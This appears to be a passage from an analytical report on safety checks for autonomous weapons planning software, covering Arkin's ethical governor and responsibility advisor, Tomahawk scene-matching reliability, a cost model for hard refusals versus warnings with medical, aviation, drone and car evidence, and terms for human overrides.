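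### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build much more ambitious checks in the late 2000s with US Army funding. He wanted software to keep an armed robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, a military's own instructions on when its forces may fight. One part, the ethical governor, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon's controls. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

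The governor stores rules as logical statements. A prohibition might forbid an attack if the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in memory from one mission to the next, while planners load the rules for each mission separately. An obligation is a rule that requires an attack, for example on enemy convoys inside a marked zone. Arkin holds that permission alone is not enough, so the governor blocks an attack that no obligation requires:

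attack allowed = target identified with enough certainty AND no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies AND expected collateral damage is acceptable

The software tests the last condition by trying combinations of weapon and release position to find the one that destroys the target with the least harm to others. The collateral damage it allows ranges from none for targets rated one in importance to a high level for those rated five. The prototype's figures for weapons and acceptable damage were hypothetical.

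Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy fighters were gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy was stopped between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. It allowed the attack because its rules permitted limited collateral damage for a target of that importance.

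This is a hard refusal based on rules that people can read, but it depends on the recogniser having identified the target correctly. Planners set the confidence threshold before the mission. Arkin's group stated that accurate identification was a major assumption of the work. If the recogniser reports a tractor as an armoured vehicle with high confidence, the governor will work as designed and apply its rules on armoured vehicles to the tractor.

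### The responsibility advisor

The governor works during the mission. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe a "responsibility advisor" for the planning stage. They partly built it into MissionLab, a program for planning robot missions. The advisor has five steps.

1. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of his latest training. The software checks them against a server, and an unauthorised user can go no further.
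2. He chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The software displays the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news, and he must accept each one.
4. It displays any prohibitions that have changed since his training, which he must also accept.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

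The advisor refuses a mission if the user lacks authority or will not accept a rule, but it does not check whether the plan complies with the rules. That check is left to the commander who approved the mission and, later, to the governor.

In the feasibility trial, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right rules in both. In the cemetery scenario, it displayed both the obligation to fire on the fighters and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. In the other, taken from a video in which a helicopter crew shot a wounded man on instruction, it displayed the rules on prisoners. Arkin and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether those rules would change anyone's decision.

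The design also allows people to overrule the governor. Two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must each send a code before the robot may make an attack that the governor forbids, and the system reports the event to higher authorities. One person can stop an attack at once. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the power to permit forbidden attacks, so that the system errs on the side of not firing.

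The governor's override logic can turn an operator's order to stop into permission to attack. It combines the governor's decision and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator stops an attack that the governor has allowed, and the governor then changes its decision to "do not fire", an override that is still on will reverse that refusal and leave the weapon free to attack. Separate "stop" and "permit" commands would avoid this.

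### Objections to Arkin's design

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical, because somebody must be answerable for a war crime and it would be unjust to blame the commander for what the machine did. Arkin and colleagues reply that responsibility becomes clear if people accept it explicitly before each mission. A typed name makes it easier to find the person who launched the weapon, but it answers Sparrow's objection about fairness only if that person knew what they were accepting. The advisor would have shown the January planner the rules on tanks but not the minimum viewing angle of 35 degrees, so she would have accepted responsibility for a risk she had no way to see.

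Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, objects that operators cannot predict what a machine that learns will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Arkin and colleagues respond that their system's rules are readable and don't change during a mission, and that the operator learns of any change before the next mission. This is a good defence of the governor, but it doesn't extend to the learned recogniser that supplies the governor's facts.

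The computer scientist Noel Sharkey raises the objection that most directly concerns target recognition. He doubts that robots can distinguish civilians from combatants, because their sensors are too crude and no one can define a civilian precisely enough for a program. Lucas (2021) counts his dispute with Arkin over "machine morality" among the prominent debates about new military technology. Arkin generally answers that robots need only do better than soldiers. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and Arkin suggests that robots could also watch the soldiers around them and report violations. These arguments concern restraint and give no reason to believe that a robot will recognise a civilian.

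More recent work also assesses recognition. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes simulating many variants of one type of mission, including the convoy beside the hospital, and scoring the weapon's behavior. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. The simulator would record both how well the weapon senses targets and how it reasons about them. Like an envelope, the score would apply to a weapon in a particular use, but it would have all the weaknesses of simulated tests. The project has not published a score for any weapon.

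### How planners approved a Tomahawk route

Tomahawk follows a planned route using an inertial system, which estimates the missile's position from its movements. Small errors build up with distance, so the missile needs to correct this estimate on the way. *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*, a 1994 article by Irani and Christ from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists three methods: satellite navigation, terrain contour matching and scene matching.

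For terrain contour matching, the missile measures the height of the ground along its path with a radar altimeter and finds the most similar strip on a stored map. Suppose it measures 40, 52, 61 and 55 metres. A stored strip of 41, 50, 62 and 56 metres differs by 1.25 metres on average, while one of 60, 58, 45 and 40 differs by about 14, so the better match is clear. If the ground is nearly flat, with heights of 40, 41, 40 and 41 metres, an error of a metre in the altimeter or the map can make the wrong strip fit better. Planners must therefore choose rugged ground. They can judge this from the map alone, because darkness and cloud do not affect the altimeter.

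Scene matching is more precise, but it uses a camera and so depends on light and season. Planners begin with a reconnaissance photograph. Their software reduces the detail, removes differences in local average brightness, and turns every remaining pixel black or white. Over the scene, the missile processes its own video frames the same way, lighting the ground with a strobe at night. It compares each frame with every position on the stored map and counts the pixels that match. At a wrong position, about half the pixels match by chance.

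An early version of the system compared the best positions from three successive frames. If at least two agreed with the missile's known movement, it accepted the result, and otherwise it made no correction. If each frame independently has a chance q of finding the true position, the chance that at least two succeed is:

3q²(1 − q) + q³

This is 97 percent at q = 0.9 and 65 percent at q = 0.6. A change such as bare trees affects all three frames, so they are not fully independent and voting helps less than the formula predicts.

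The analysts measured reliability as the predicted probability of correct update, the chance that the missile would find its true position from a given scene. They estimated this probability with models of moving shadows, seasonal foliage, camera noise and similar-looking patterns elsewhere in the scene. Then they set the conditions under which each map could be used with "acceptable reliability". McDonnell Douglas built some of these models into the planning system that the US Navy used for its strikes on Iraq in 1991.

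Maps also went out of date. At planned intervals, analysts compared a new photograph of each scene with the old one and made a new map if too much had changed. In an example from a city with many trees, they concluded that a summer map was unlikely to match reliably in winter. The January planner lacked this kind of check, though the analysts' check concerned navigation.

The forecasts had errors. Engineers flew the camera on test aircraft, collected nearly 10,000 frames from one series of flights in 1991, and compared the results with the models. In one scene, the models predicted that errors in scale, rotation and alignment would reduce the match by 2 percent, but the measured loss was 8 percent. An overestimate of the effect of noise seems to have offset this error. The predicted total can then be correct for familiar scenes but wrong for scenes with a different mix of errors.

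The models also assumed that a pixel had at least a 50 percent chance of matching the map. In flight, pixels in some areas never matched. A feature that has changed since the photograph, such as a new roof, can fail to match in every frame, and a model that treats every mismatch as random will overestimate the chance of a match there.

Irani and Christ describe software that displayed its forecast as colours over the scene. A trained analyst, rather than the software, decided whether the map was usable. Scenes with marginal forecasts received a closer look, which could involve editing the shadows out of a photograph by hand to see how the scene would appear without them. Irani and Christ call that process "inherently subjective".

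### How far the checks extend to recognition

| Tool | What it checks | Data it uses | Result when a plan or attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch acceptability region | Whether the weapon can reach the target | A model of the weapon's flight, and wind | Planner sees that the release point is outside; no public account of a lock |
| Impact zones | Where a missile may come down | Planned zones and the missile's estimated position | Missile should give up the attack; details not public |
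| No-strike list at Kunduz | Whether the target is a protected place | Coordinates on the list | Depended on a person noticing |
| Ethical governor | Whether the rules allow an attack | Stored rules, and the class that the recogniser reports | Hard refusal, with an override by two people |
| Responsibility advisor | Whether the user has authority and accepts the rules | Training records and stored rules | Hard refusal if not |
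| Tomahawk scene matching | Whether the missile will recognise the ground | Photographs and models of light and season | Forecast for an analyst, who decides |

Planning tools check geometry well because the physics is predictable. Their checks on geography depend on the accuracy of the lists and coordinates that people supply. Only the Tomahawk forecast concerns recognition, and it was easier to make than a forecast for a target recogniser. Analysts had a photograph of the scene that the missile would look for, and the ground could not move or be hidden under a net as a vehicle can. The matching process was also simple enough to model step by step with formulas. Engineers have no comparable formulas for a neural network, so they have to rely much more on test flights.

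A wrong refusal also did less harm to a Tomahawk's mission. A missile that rejected a doubtful match lost one position fix and could try again at the next scene, whereas a loitering munition that rejects a doubtful target may have no other target to attack.

Planners could reuse one part of the Tomahawk method directly by running the recogniser on recent photographs of the search area before a mission and counting how many barns and tractors it reports as armour. The photographs would need to resemble the weapon camera's view in angle, resolution and sensor type, so planners would probably have to send a reconnaissance drone with the same camera. This test could have exposed the problem with tractors in the January valley before anyone launched a weapon, but it would not show whether the recogniser can find a tank under a net.

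## Hard refusal and advisory warning compared

Nobody has published a trial in which some planners met a refusal and others a warning for the same kind of weapon mission. But hospitals, air forces, a drone maker and car companies have also had to choose between the two, and some of them measured the results. They most often quote the share of warnings that people ignore. That figure alone is weak evidence for choosing between refusals and warnings, as a simple model shows.

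### What the choice depends on

Suppose planning software flags t plans that are outside the validity envelope and f plans that are inside it. If the software only warns, planners ignore a share o of the true warnings, and each bad mission that follows does harm M on average. They also obey a share u of the false warnings, and each sound mission they give up is a loss of F. If the software refuses instead, none of the flagged missions goes ahead, so the army loses all f sound ones.

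cost of warning = t·o·M + f·u·F

cost of refusing = f·F

Refusal is therefore the better choice when:

t·o·M > f·(1 − u)·F

In the earlier example of 200 plans, the check flagged 18 bad plans and 18 sound ones. If planners ignore half of the true warnings and obey a fifth of the false ones, the left side comes to 9M and the right side to 14.4F. The army should therefore choose hard refusal if flying a bad mission does more than 1.6 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a sound one.

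M may not be much larger than F, even though M involves dead farmers and F a missed tank, because M is an average over all missions outside the envelope and many of those would go well. Suppose hitting a tractor is 20 times as bad as losing a sound mission, and hitting the armour is worth F. If a mission outside the envelope hits a tractor with probability p, then M = 20pF − (1 − p)F, which exceeds 1.6F once p is above about 12 percent. Over snow, p might be 2 percent or 60 percent, because nobody has tested there. F can also be large if the missed armour goes on to reach someone's infantry.

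| Situation | t | f | o | u | Refuse if M exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 18 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6F |
| Planners ignore 93 percent of all warnings, true or false | 18 | 18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1.0F |
| Planners ignore half of all warnings, true or false | 18 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0F |
| Planners are good at telling true warnings from false | 18 | 18 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.0F |
| Planners submit few bad plans | 4 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.0F |

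The second and third rows have the same threshold, although planners in one ignore nearly twice as many warnings. The threshold depends on whether they ignore the right ones. A planner who has just seen a photograph of bare ground can judge a warning about snow better than the software can. She can't do the same for a warning about the viewing angle, because nothing she can look at shows how the recogniser behaves at 30 degrees.

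The model treats a refusal as final and assumes that planners stay honest. Neither holds in practice.

### A dangerous pair of drugs

The best-designed comparison comes from two hospitals in Philadelphia. Warfarin stops blood from clotting, and patients who take it with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some went ahead anyway. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how their team randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians into two groups. One group kept getting the phone calls, while the other got a "nearly hard stop", an on-screen message that blocked the second drug. Clinicians could override it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular type of pneumonia.

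Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent) in the blocked group, and in 20 of 148 cases that would have triggered an alert (13.5 percent) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the block cut the odds of reordering by 88 percent.

Four of the 52 patients with alerts in the blocked group then went without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment, and two waited one and three days for warfarin. The hospital's ethics board ended the trial after six of the planned seven months. The board had hesitated to allow the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it seemed wrong to withhold it from half the clinicians.

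The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But nobody had reviewed the records of patients who got both drugs to see how many bled. Strom and Schinnar concede they cannot say whether the block did more good than harm. In the model's terms, the trial showed that refusal changes behaviour and that F is real, but it did not measure M. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

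The trial applies to mission planning in that skilled people under time pressure were blocked from something they thought they needed. However, its comparison group got a phone call from a pharmacist, which is a more personal warning than a message on a screen. The alerts were also factually right, because the computer had a record of each patient's drugs. The patients harmed were those who needed the blocked drug anyway. Their situation is closer to that of a commander who needs a strike despite the missing tests than to that of one whose plan the software rejected because of a wrong snow forecast. A commander may also have less time to resolve a block, since a column of armour may be gone in 20 minutes, while a patient is usually still in hospital the next morning.

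Making a warning harder to dismiss may not give it the same effect as a hard refusal. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the alert before continuing, but it worked no better than a standard alert that required no response.

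### Other hard stops in hospitals

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, which are alerts that either prevent an action altogether or require a third party to lift the block. Most of the articles reported improvements. Only four compared a hard stop directly with a softer alert, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. The hard stop did better in three of them. In the fourth, which concerned renewing orders to restrain patients, both kinds of alert did better than no alert, but neither did better than the other.

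None of the studies compared the harm caused by the two kinds of alert, which is the comparison a planner choosing between them would most want. Published studies may also underrepresent failed hard stops, because hospitals that quietly abandoned them are less likely to have published.

Hard stops have a better record where a wrong refusal does little harm. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes a hospital that blocked unnecessary tests for a gut infection. Testing fell, and staff reported no harm from delayed tests. A patient can usually wait a day for a test more safely than for a blood thinner, so the two results are compatible. An army could likewise expect a wrong refusal to do less harm when the target is a parked radar, which will probably be there tomorrow, than when the targets are moving tanks.

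Doctors can also do harm by following an alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It also mentions a hospital where surgical wound infections rose after it introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses in heart surgery. The model includes this harm as the term f·u·F on the warning side, which is easy to forget when a warning seems harmless next to a block.

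### Limits on infusion pumps

A smart infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein and checks the programmed dose against a library of limits that the hospital sets. A nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one. The pump is the closest of the medical examples to planning software, because a person programs it and it compares the numbers with a stored list.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. On average, nurses overrode 92.9 percent of soft-limit alerts and 97.8 percent of the alerts that appear when someone changes the rate by a large step. The pumps issued about one alert for every three infusions, and many of these presumably concerned changes the nurse had made on purpose.

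All of the researchers work for Baxter, which makes the pumps, and their data come from one type of pump. The researchers also counted every hard-limit alert as a "good catch", which is part of the reason hard limits account for 68 percent of the good catches. They could not tell how many of the doses that triggered those alerts were mistakes.

A smaller study, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019), did check, using three years of records from an intensive care unit for newborns. Hard limits blocked 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some of them by a factor of 7 to 29. The researchers examined 20 of the blocks and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses were filling the tubing with the drug and had set a high rate to save time, so the baby would not have received the dose on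 the screen. That is a false refusal rate of 25 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent.

A warning can be worth keeping even if people usually ignore it. Nurses in the same unit dismissed 79 percent of the soft-limit alerts about high doses, but the remaining alerts led them to cancel or reprogram 2,093 infusions, 13 times as many as the hard limits blocked. The hard limits stopped the enormous errors, while many of the doses above a soft limit exceeded it by only 20 to 50 percent.

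None of this gives an army a value for o, because an override rate mixes true warnings with false ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of medical alerts and found that only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Nurses also see far more alerts than a planner would, and their dose limits are usually based on much better evidence than 200 passes over a test range. An army would have to measure o and u in exercises by giving planners a mixture of true and false warnings and recording which they obeyed.

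### Pulling up before the ground

Fighter aircraft have long warned their pilots when they are approaching the ground, but a warning works only if the pilot is conscious, believes it and has time to react. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), flying a working aircraft into the ground is still the most common cause of fighter losses and deaths. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed an automatic ground collision avoidance system that compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map. The system takes control and pulls the aircraft up at the last instant before a crash becomes unavoidable.

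Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If the trials were independent, the formula used earlier for test flights puts the failure rate below 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Within four months it had saved two pilots, the first during a steep strafing attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the fourth confirmed save, in which the pilot had passed out and so could not have responded to a warning.

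Defence Blog reports that Lockheed Martin later put the total at ten pilots and nine F-16s, though that count is now some years old. Air forces are still adopting the system. After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster installation, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel is also due to install it.

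The saves are good evidence that taking control adds something, because in each case the pilot and any earlier warnings had failed. They exclude attacks that the system broke off when the pilot would have recovered anyway, so they can't be used to estimate F. The system's designers kept such interventions rare by making it wait until the last instant, by which time a pilot who means to pull out of a dive will nearly always have done so. Almost every intervention is therefore necessary. With f close to zero, taking control is the better choice in the model at almost any value of M, and M here is the loss of a pilot and an aircraft.

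Unlike the aircraft system, planning software has to decide an hour or more before the weapon arrives, when the snow and the nets are still guesses. The aircraft system also relies on a terrain map that hardly changes and describes terrain an enemy cannot move. The comparison therefore works best for limits that a planning tool can calculate from a map and a clock. Even so, the aircraft system has a pilot override.

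### Drones that stopped refusing

For years, DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, used software to keep its drones out of zones around airports, prisons and other sensitive sites unless the pilot got the zone unlocked. In January 2025 it dropped these blocks in the United States, where its app now shows official airspace data and a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI had made the same change in several European countries the year before.

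The company argued that the pilot is responsible for obeying the law, and that drones now broadcast a signal regulators can use to identify them. False refusals were also a nuisance, because a surveyor or fire crew with permission to fly near an airport still had to get the software to allow the flight.

Four days before the announcement, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The enforced zones had not prevented that flight. It is hard to say whether dangerous flights have become more common since the announcement. The Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of drones near aircraft and airports, but witnesses seldom know who made the drone, let alone whether its pilot had dismissed a warning. The number of reports could also change because there are more drones or more people looking for them.

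The DJI case is therefore weak evidence about safety, and is more useful for showing why it matters who sets the rules. DJI heard from customers it wrongly refused, while the harm from a collision would fall mostly on other people. An army can have the opposite problem if testers control the limits, because a tester may be blamed for a wrong strike but not for an attack that never took place.

### Cars locked to mapped roads

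General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel only on roads that each company has mapped and approved. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, was for motorway-type roads without crossings, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In 2016 a driver using it died in Florida when his car struck a lorry crossing the highway. The following year, US accident investigators recommended that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla held that the driver decides where to use them.

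In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls. NHTSA immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall was enough, partly because drivers could reverse some of the changes.

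Restricting a system to mapped roads did not solve the problem either. Ford's BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways, but it did not restrict use to suitable light or speeds. NHTSA began investigating it in 2024 after two crashes that killed three people. In both, a Ford with BlueCruise switched on hit a stationary car at night on one of these highways. In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded the investigation after finding that the system had limited ability to detect stationary vehicles.

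A planning tool that checked only the search area would have the same weakness. The Autopilot findings are also relevant because the January planner's manual contained a correct warning that the software did not enforce. But unlike a driver, who can still brake, a planner whose weapon has no radio link can't intervene after launch. No one can tell from these investigations how much safer a lock is, because the makers do not publish comparable mileage and the locked systems run on the safest kinds of road.

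### Planners who enter false values

People may respond to a refusal by entering whatever answer gets them past it. In three of ten studies on user experience, Powers and colleagues found that hospital staff accepted hard stops poorly and worked around them. TechTarget reports that researchers in one study suspected users of entering wrong data to stay below the level that triggered the block. In another, doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route and left contradictory records. Mission planners who learn that the software refuses missions in snow may similarly start entering "wet" instead of "snow".

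A false entry made to get past a refusal can leave the army worse off than a warning would. It records a mission over snow as a routine mission over wet ground, so anyone who later uses the records to judge the recogniser will draw the wrong conclusions about how it performs over wet ground. If someone had overridden a warning instead, the record would show that they launched the mission over snow against advice.

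The risk depends on which value the planner would have to falsify. In the August mission, the tool shortened the time window because the sun would be too low after 18:00. If the planner enters 18:00 to satisfy the tool, the weapon will stop searching at 18:00, because the same number goes into the mission file. The search area and the altitude work the same way, so she gains nothing by lying about them. But the weapon never uses the entry for ground condition, so she can get the mission she wanted by falsely entering "wet".

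Designers should therefore take such values from a source that the planner can't edit, such as a forecast or a satellite image, and let her dispute a value but not replace it. This would work for snow but not for nets, where the only source is somebody's word. The software also has to explain its refusals so that planners can fix their plans, and a dishonest planner can learn from each explanation what to type. That risk is worth taking, since most planners will be trying to fix the plan, but it is a reason to log each change that turns a refusal into an acceptance.

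### A refused strike made with a cruder weapon

A commander who can't get a mission file may use another weapon. If the software refuses the loitering munition and he shells the valley instead, the refusal upholds the army's test standards but may put the farmers in more danger, because unguided shells can land a hundred metres or more from where the crew aimed them.

Nurses do something similar with infusion pumps. Every smart pump has a basic mode that bypasses the library and its limits. In the study by Souza and colleagues, nurses ran 542,051 infusions in this mode, about 4 percent of the total. In the unit that Melton and colleagues studied, the figure was 13 percent. The data don't show how many of these infusions followed a refusal. Staff in the newborn unit said they used basic mode because the library did not include all their fluids.

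The cost model can take this into account. If a share s of refused missions goes ahead with a substitute, and each substitute strike does net harm S, then refusing a bad mission saves only M − s·S. Suppose M is 2F, which was enough to justify refusal in the first example. If half the refused missions turn into shelling with a net harm of 2F each, the saving falls to F and a warning becomes the better choice. (This leaves F as it was, although shelling would also change the cost of a false refusal.)

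Still, the substitute weapon is not always worse. An armed drone whose operator watches the video is cruder than one that finds its own targets, but the operator can see that a vehicle is a tractor. Even artillery can be safer than an untested target recogniser if an observer has the target in view and the nearest farm is three kilometres away. The objection is strongest when nobody can see the target and the army has plenty of shells.

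A tool can make a bad substitution less likely by offering a better one, such as a smaller search area, a later launch or a weapon with a live operator. The army can also require the same checks for the replacement strike, including the no-strike list and an estimate of civilian harm, because commanders in a hurry will choose unguided fire if it needs less paperwork than a drone with a recogniser. The pump data also suggest testing in the conditions that crews actually meet, so that they have less reason to leave the system.

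### Acceptance taken as endorsement

A planner who has seen the software block three missions may assume that it would have blocked the fourth if anything were wrong. With a tool that only warns, people can also read the absence of a warning as approval, but a tool that can refuse plans probably looks more authoritative.

A US government-sponsored review of medical alerts, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, lists overdependence on alerts among their unintended consequences, though it finds that they reduce medication errors overall. A dose can pass a check because it is within the limits for the drug and still be wrong for the patient. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey in which Husch and colleagues found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 of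 the wrong drug, and estimated that a smart pump would have prevented only one of these 51 errors.

Overdependence would have to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a good check. In the earlier example, software with no information about nets would miss at least five of the 20 bad plans. Careful planners with no software might miss 12, so a tool that missed only those five would be an improvement even if the planners stopped checking. The tool makes things worse only if it catches fewer bad plans than the planners used to. That could happen with a tool that checks only one or two conditions, as the lock on BlueCruise did.

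Listing the unchecked conditions on the screen would help, but even a good display will lose its effect after dozens of missions. Trainers could occasionally insert a plan with an error that the software can't detect and see whether anybody notices.

### Refusing some limits and warning on others

An army can choose different responses for different limits. TechTarget describes three tiers of hospital alert: hard stops, soft stops that the user can override by entering a reason, and passive messages. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studies a Japanese hospital's system that separates drug pairs doctors should not combine from pairs they should combine only with caution. Infusion pumps put a soft and a hard limit on the same number, so the pump warns about a slightly high dose and refuses a huge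 one.

The flagged plans from the earlier example show how much a graded design can reduce losses. All 12 plans that broke limits on known conditions were bad, but only six of the 24 flagged on the basis of forecasts were. With o and u as before, refusal is better than warning for the first group at any positive value of M, but for the second group only if M exceeds 4.8F. If M is 3F, the army loses 18F by refusing every flagged plan, 30.6F by warning about every one, and 12.6F by refusing the first group and warning about the second.

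For the invented munition, a graded tool might respond like this:

| Condition in the plan | What is known | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing angle of 20 degrees | Tests show too many mistakes | Refuse |
| Viewing angle of 38 degrees | The best estimate of the error rate is acceptable, but its confidence bound is not | Warn, and show both figures |
| Snow in this morning's photographs | Nobody has tested over snow | Refuse |
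| One-in-seven chance of rain | A forecast | Refer to a meteorologist, and warn if none is available |
| Nets | Nobody can look this up | Ask for a signed assumption |

The entry for snow is the most debatable. The recogniser may work well over snow, in which case the army would lose a whole winter of missions by refusing them. The argument for refusing is that the planner knows no more than the software about how well the recogniser works there. Her judgement is valuable when she has information that the software lacks, such as a fresh photograph of bare ground, but she cannot learn from a photograph whether a network trained in summer will mistake a snow-covered tractor for a tank. A commander with the power to lift a refusal may still decide that the risk is worth taking.

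The software's response could also depend on what else is in the search area. M is much lower over open sea, where a false target is most likely to be a wave, than in a valley with 40 tractors. The software could therefore warn about an untested condition over the sea and refuse in the valley. This would be harder to explain to planners, who might get a warning one day and a refusal another for the same snow conditions. It would also require an up-to-date count of the people living in the search area.

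Planners are also more likely to accept refusals if they are rare. One study in the review by Powers and colleagues attributed its users' acceptance of hard stops to how rarely they appeared. A planner who meets a refusal twice a year, each time for a reason she can verify on the map, has little reason to look for a workaround.

Graded designs also have a weakness, because someone can move a limit from one grade to another. After a few complaints about lost missions, an officer might change snow from a refusal to a warning, much as DJI did with its zones. This would end all future refusals over snow without anyone having to justify any particular mission. The change should therefore require new test results that support it and at least as much authority as overriding a single refusal.

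## Who may override a refusal, and on what terms

A planning tool that can refuse a mission needs a way for a person to overrule it. The tested limits will sometimes be wrong, and in some battles a weapon untested in those conditions is still the best one available. If an override takes one click, the refusal is only a warning, but if it takes an hour, the commander will lose the target or tell his planner to enter false data.

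### Battle short

Many military machines have a "battle short" switch, which bypasses some of their protective devices in combat. The name comes from crews who bridged, or shorted, the fuses before a fight so that a blown fuse could not stop the equipment. NATO defines battle short as the capability to bypass certain safety features, such as protection against overheating and circuit overload, so that they do not interrupt the mission.

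*Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a page of US Navy training material, describes the battle short switch on a computer. Normally, an interlock cuts the power if a failed part or inadequate cooling makes the computer overheat. With the switch on, the computer keeps running, and some models sound a horn to warn of the heat. The interlock measures only temperature, so it would cut the power even if the ship were under attack. Its designer assumed that burning out the computer is worse than losing the use of it for an hour, which is true in harbour but may be false when a missile is approaching.

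In the diesel generator described in the US Army manual *TM 9-6115-668-13*, the switch energises a single contactor, a heavy-duty relay, which disables several of the generator's control relays and lights an indicator lamp. Because one part does both jobs, the crew can't disable the relays without lighting the lamp unless the lamp or its wiring fails. A planning tool could copy this by recording the override in the mission file and the log in the same step that releases the refused file.

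Battle short is a poor model in other ways. A crew that runs an overheating computer mostly endangers its own equipment and can switch it off when smoke appears, whereas a commander who overrides a limit on a recogniser endangers farmers or other people's troops and can't stop the weapon if it has no radio link. Battle short also stays on until someone turns it off. An override of a tested limit should instead cover only one mission and one named limit, so that permission to search over wet ground doesn't also permit a search over a village.

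### Six terms for an override

An army can attach several terms to an override. No public document describes them for a fielded tool of this kind, so the times in the table are rough guesses for a small unit whose officers share a command post.

| Term | What it prevents | Time | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Overriding by reflex | 1 minute | None |
| Second person | One person's haste or error | 1 to 2 minutes | None, if both are present |
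| Code from a higher authority | A local decision that ignores other units or wider risks | 5 to 15 minutes | Voice or data link |
| Expiry time | Use of the file after the situation has changed | None, unless the launch is late | None |
| Narrower mission | Much of the harm if the recogniser fails | 1 to 3 minutes | None |
| Permanent record | Later disputes about who decided and why | None | A link at some later time |

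Requiring planners to type a reason for an override does little by itself. Nurses override more than nine in ten soft-limit alerts on infusion pumps, and a planner in a hurry will type "operational necessity" just as readily. The tool would collect more useful information if planners had to answer a specific question about something it has no data on, such as whether anyone has seen farm machinery in the search area, when, and who reported it.

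Requiring a second person's approval helps only if he is willing to disagree with the first. Suppose a commander and his deputy would each approve three in ten unsound requests. If they judge independently, both will approve only nine in a hundred. If the deputy follows the commander half the time and judges independently otherwise, the figure rises to about one in five. Requiring both approvals also stops more good missions. If each man rejects one sound request in ten, independent judgement by both blocks 19 percent of the sound ones. Arkin's two-person override ideally pairs the operator with his superior, who may be harder to contradict than a colleague from another branch.

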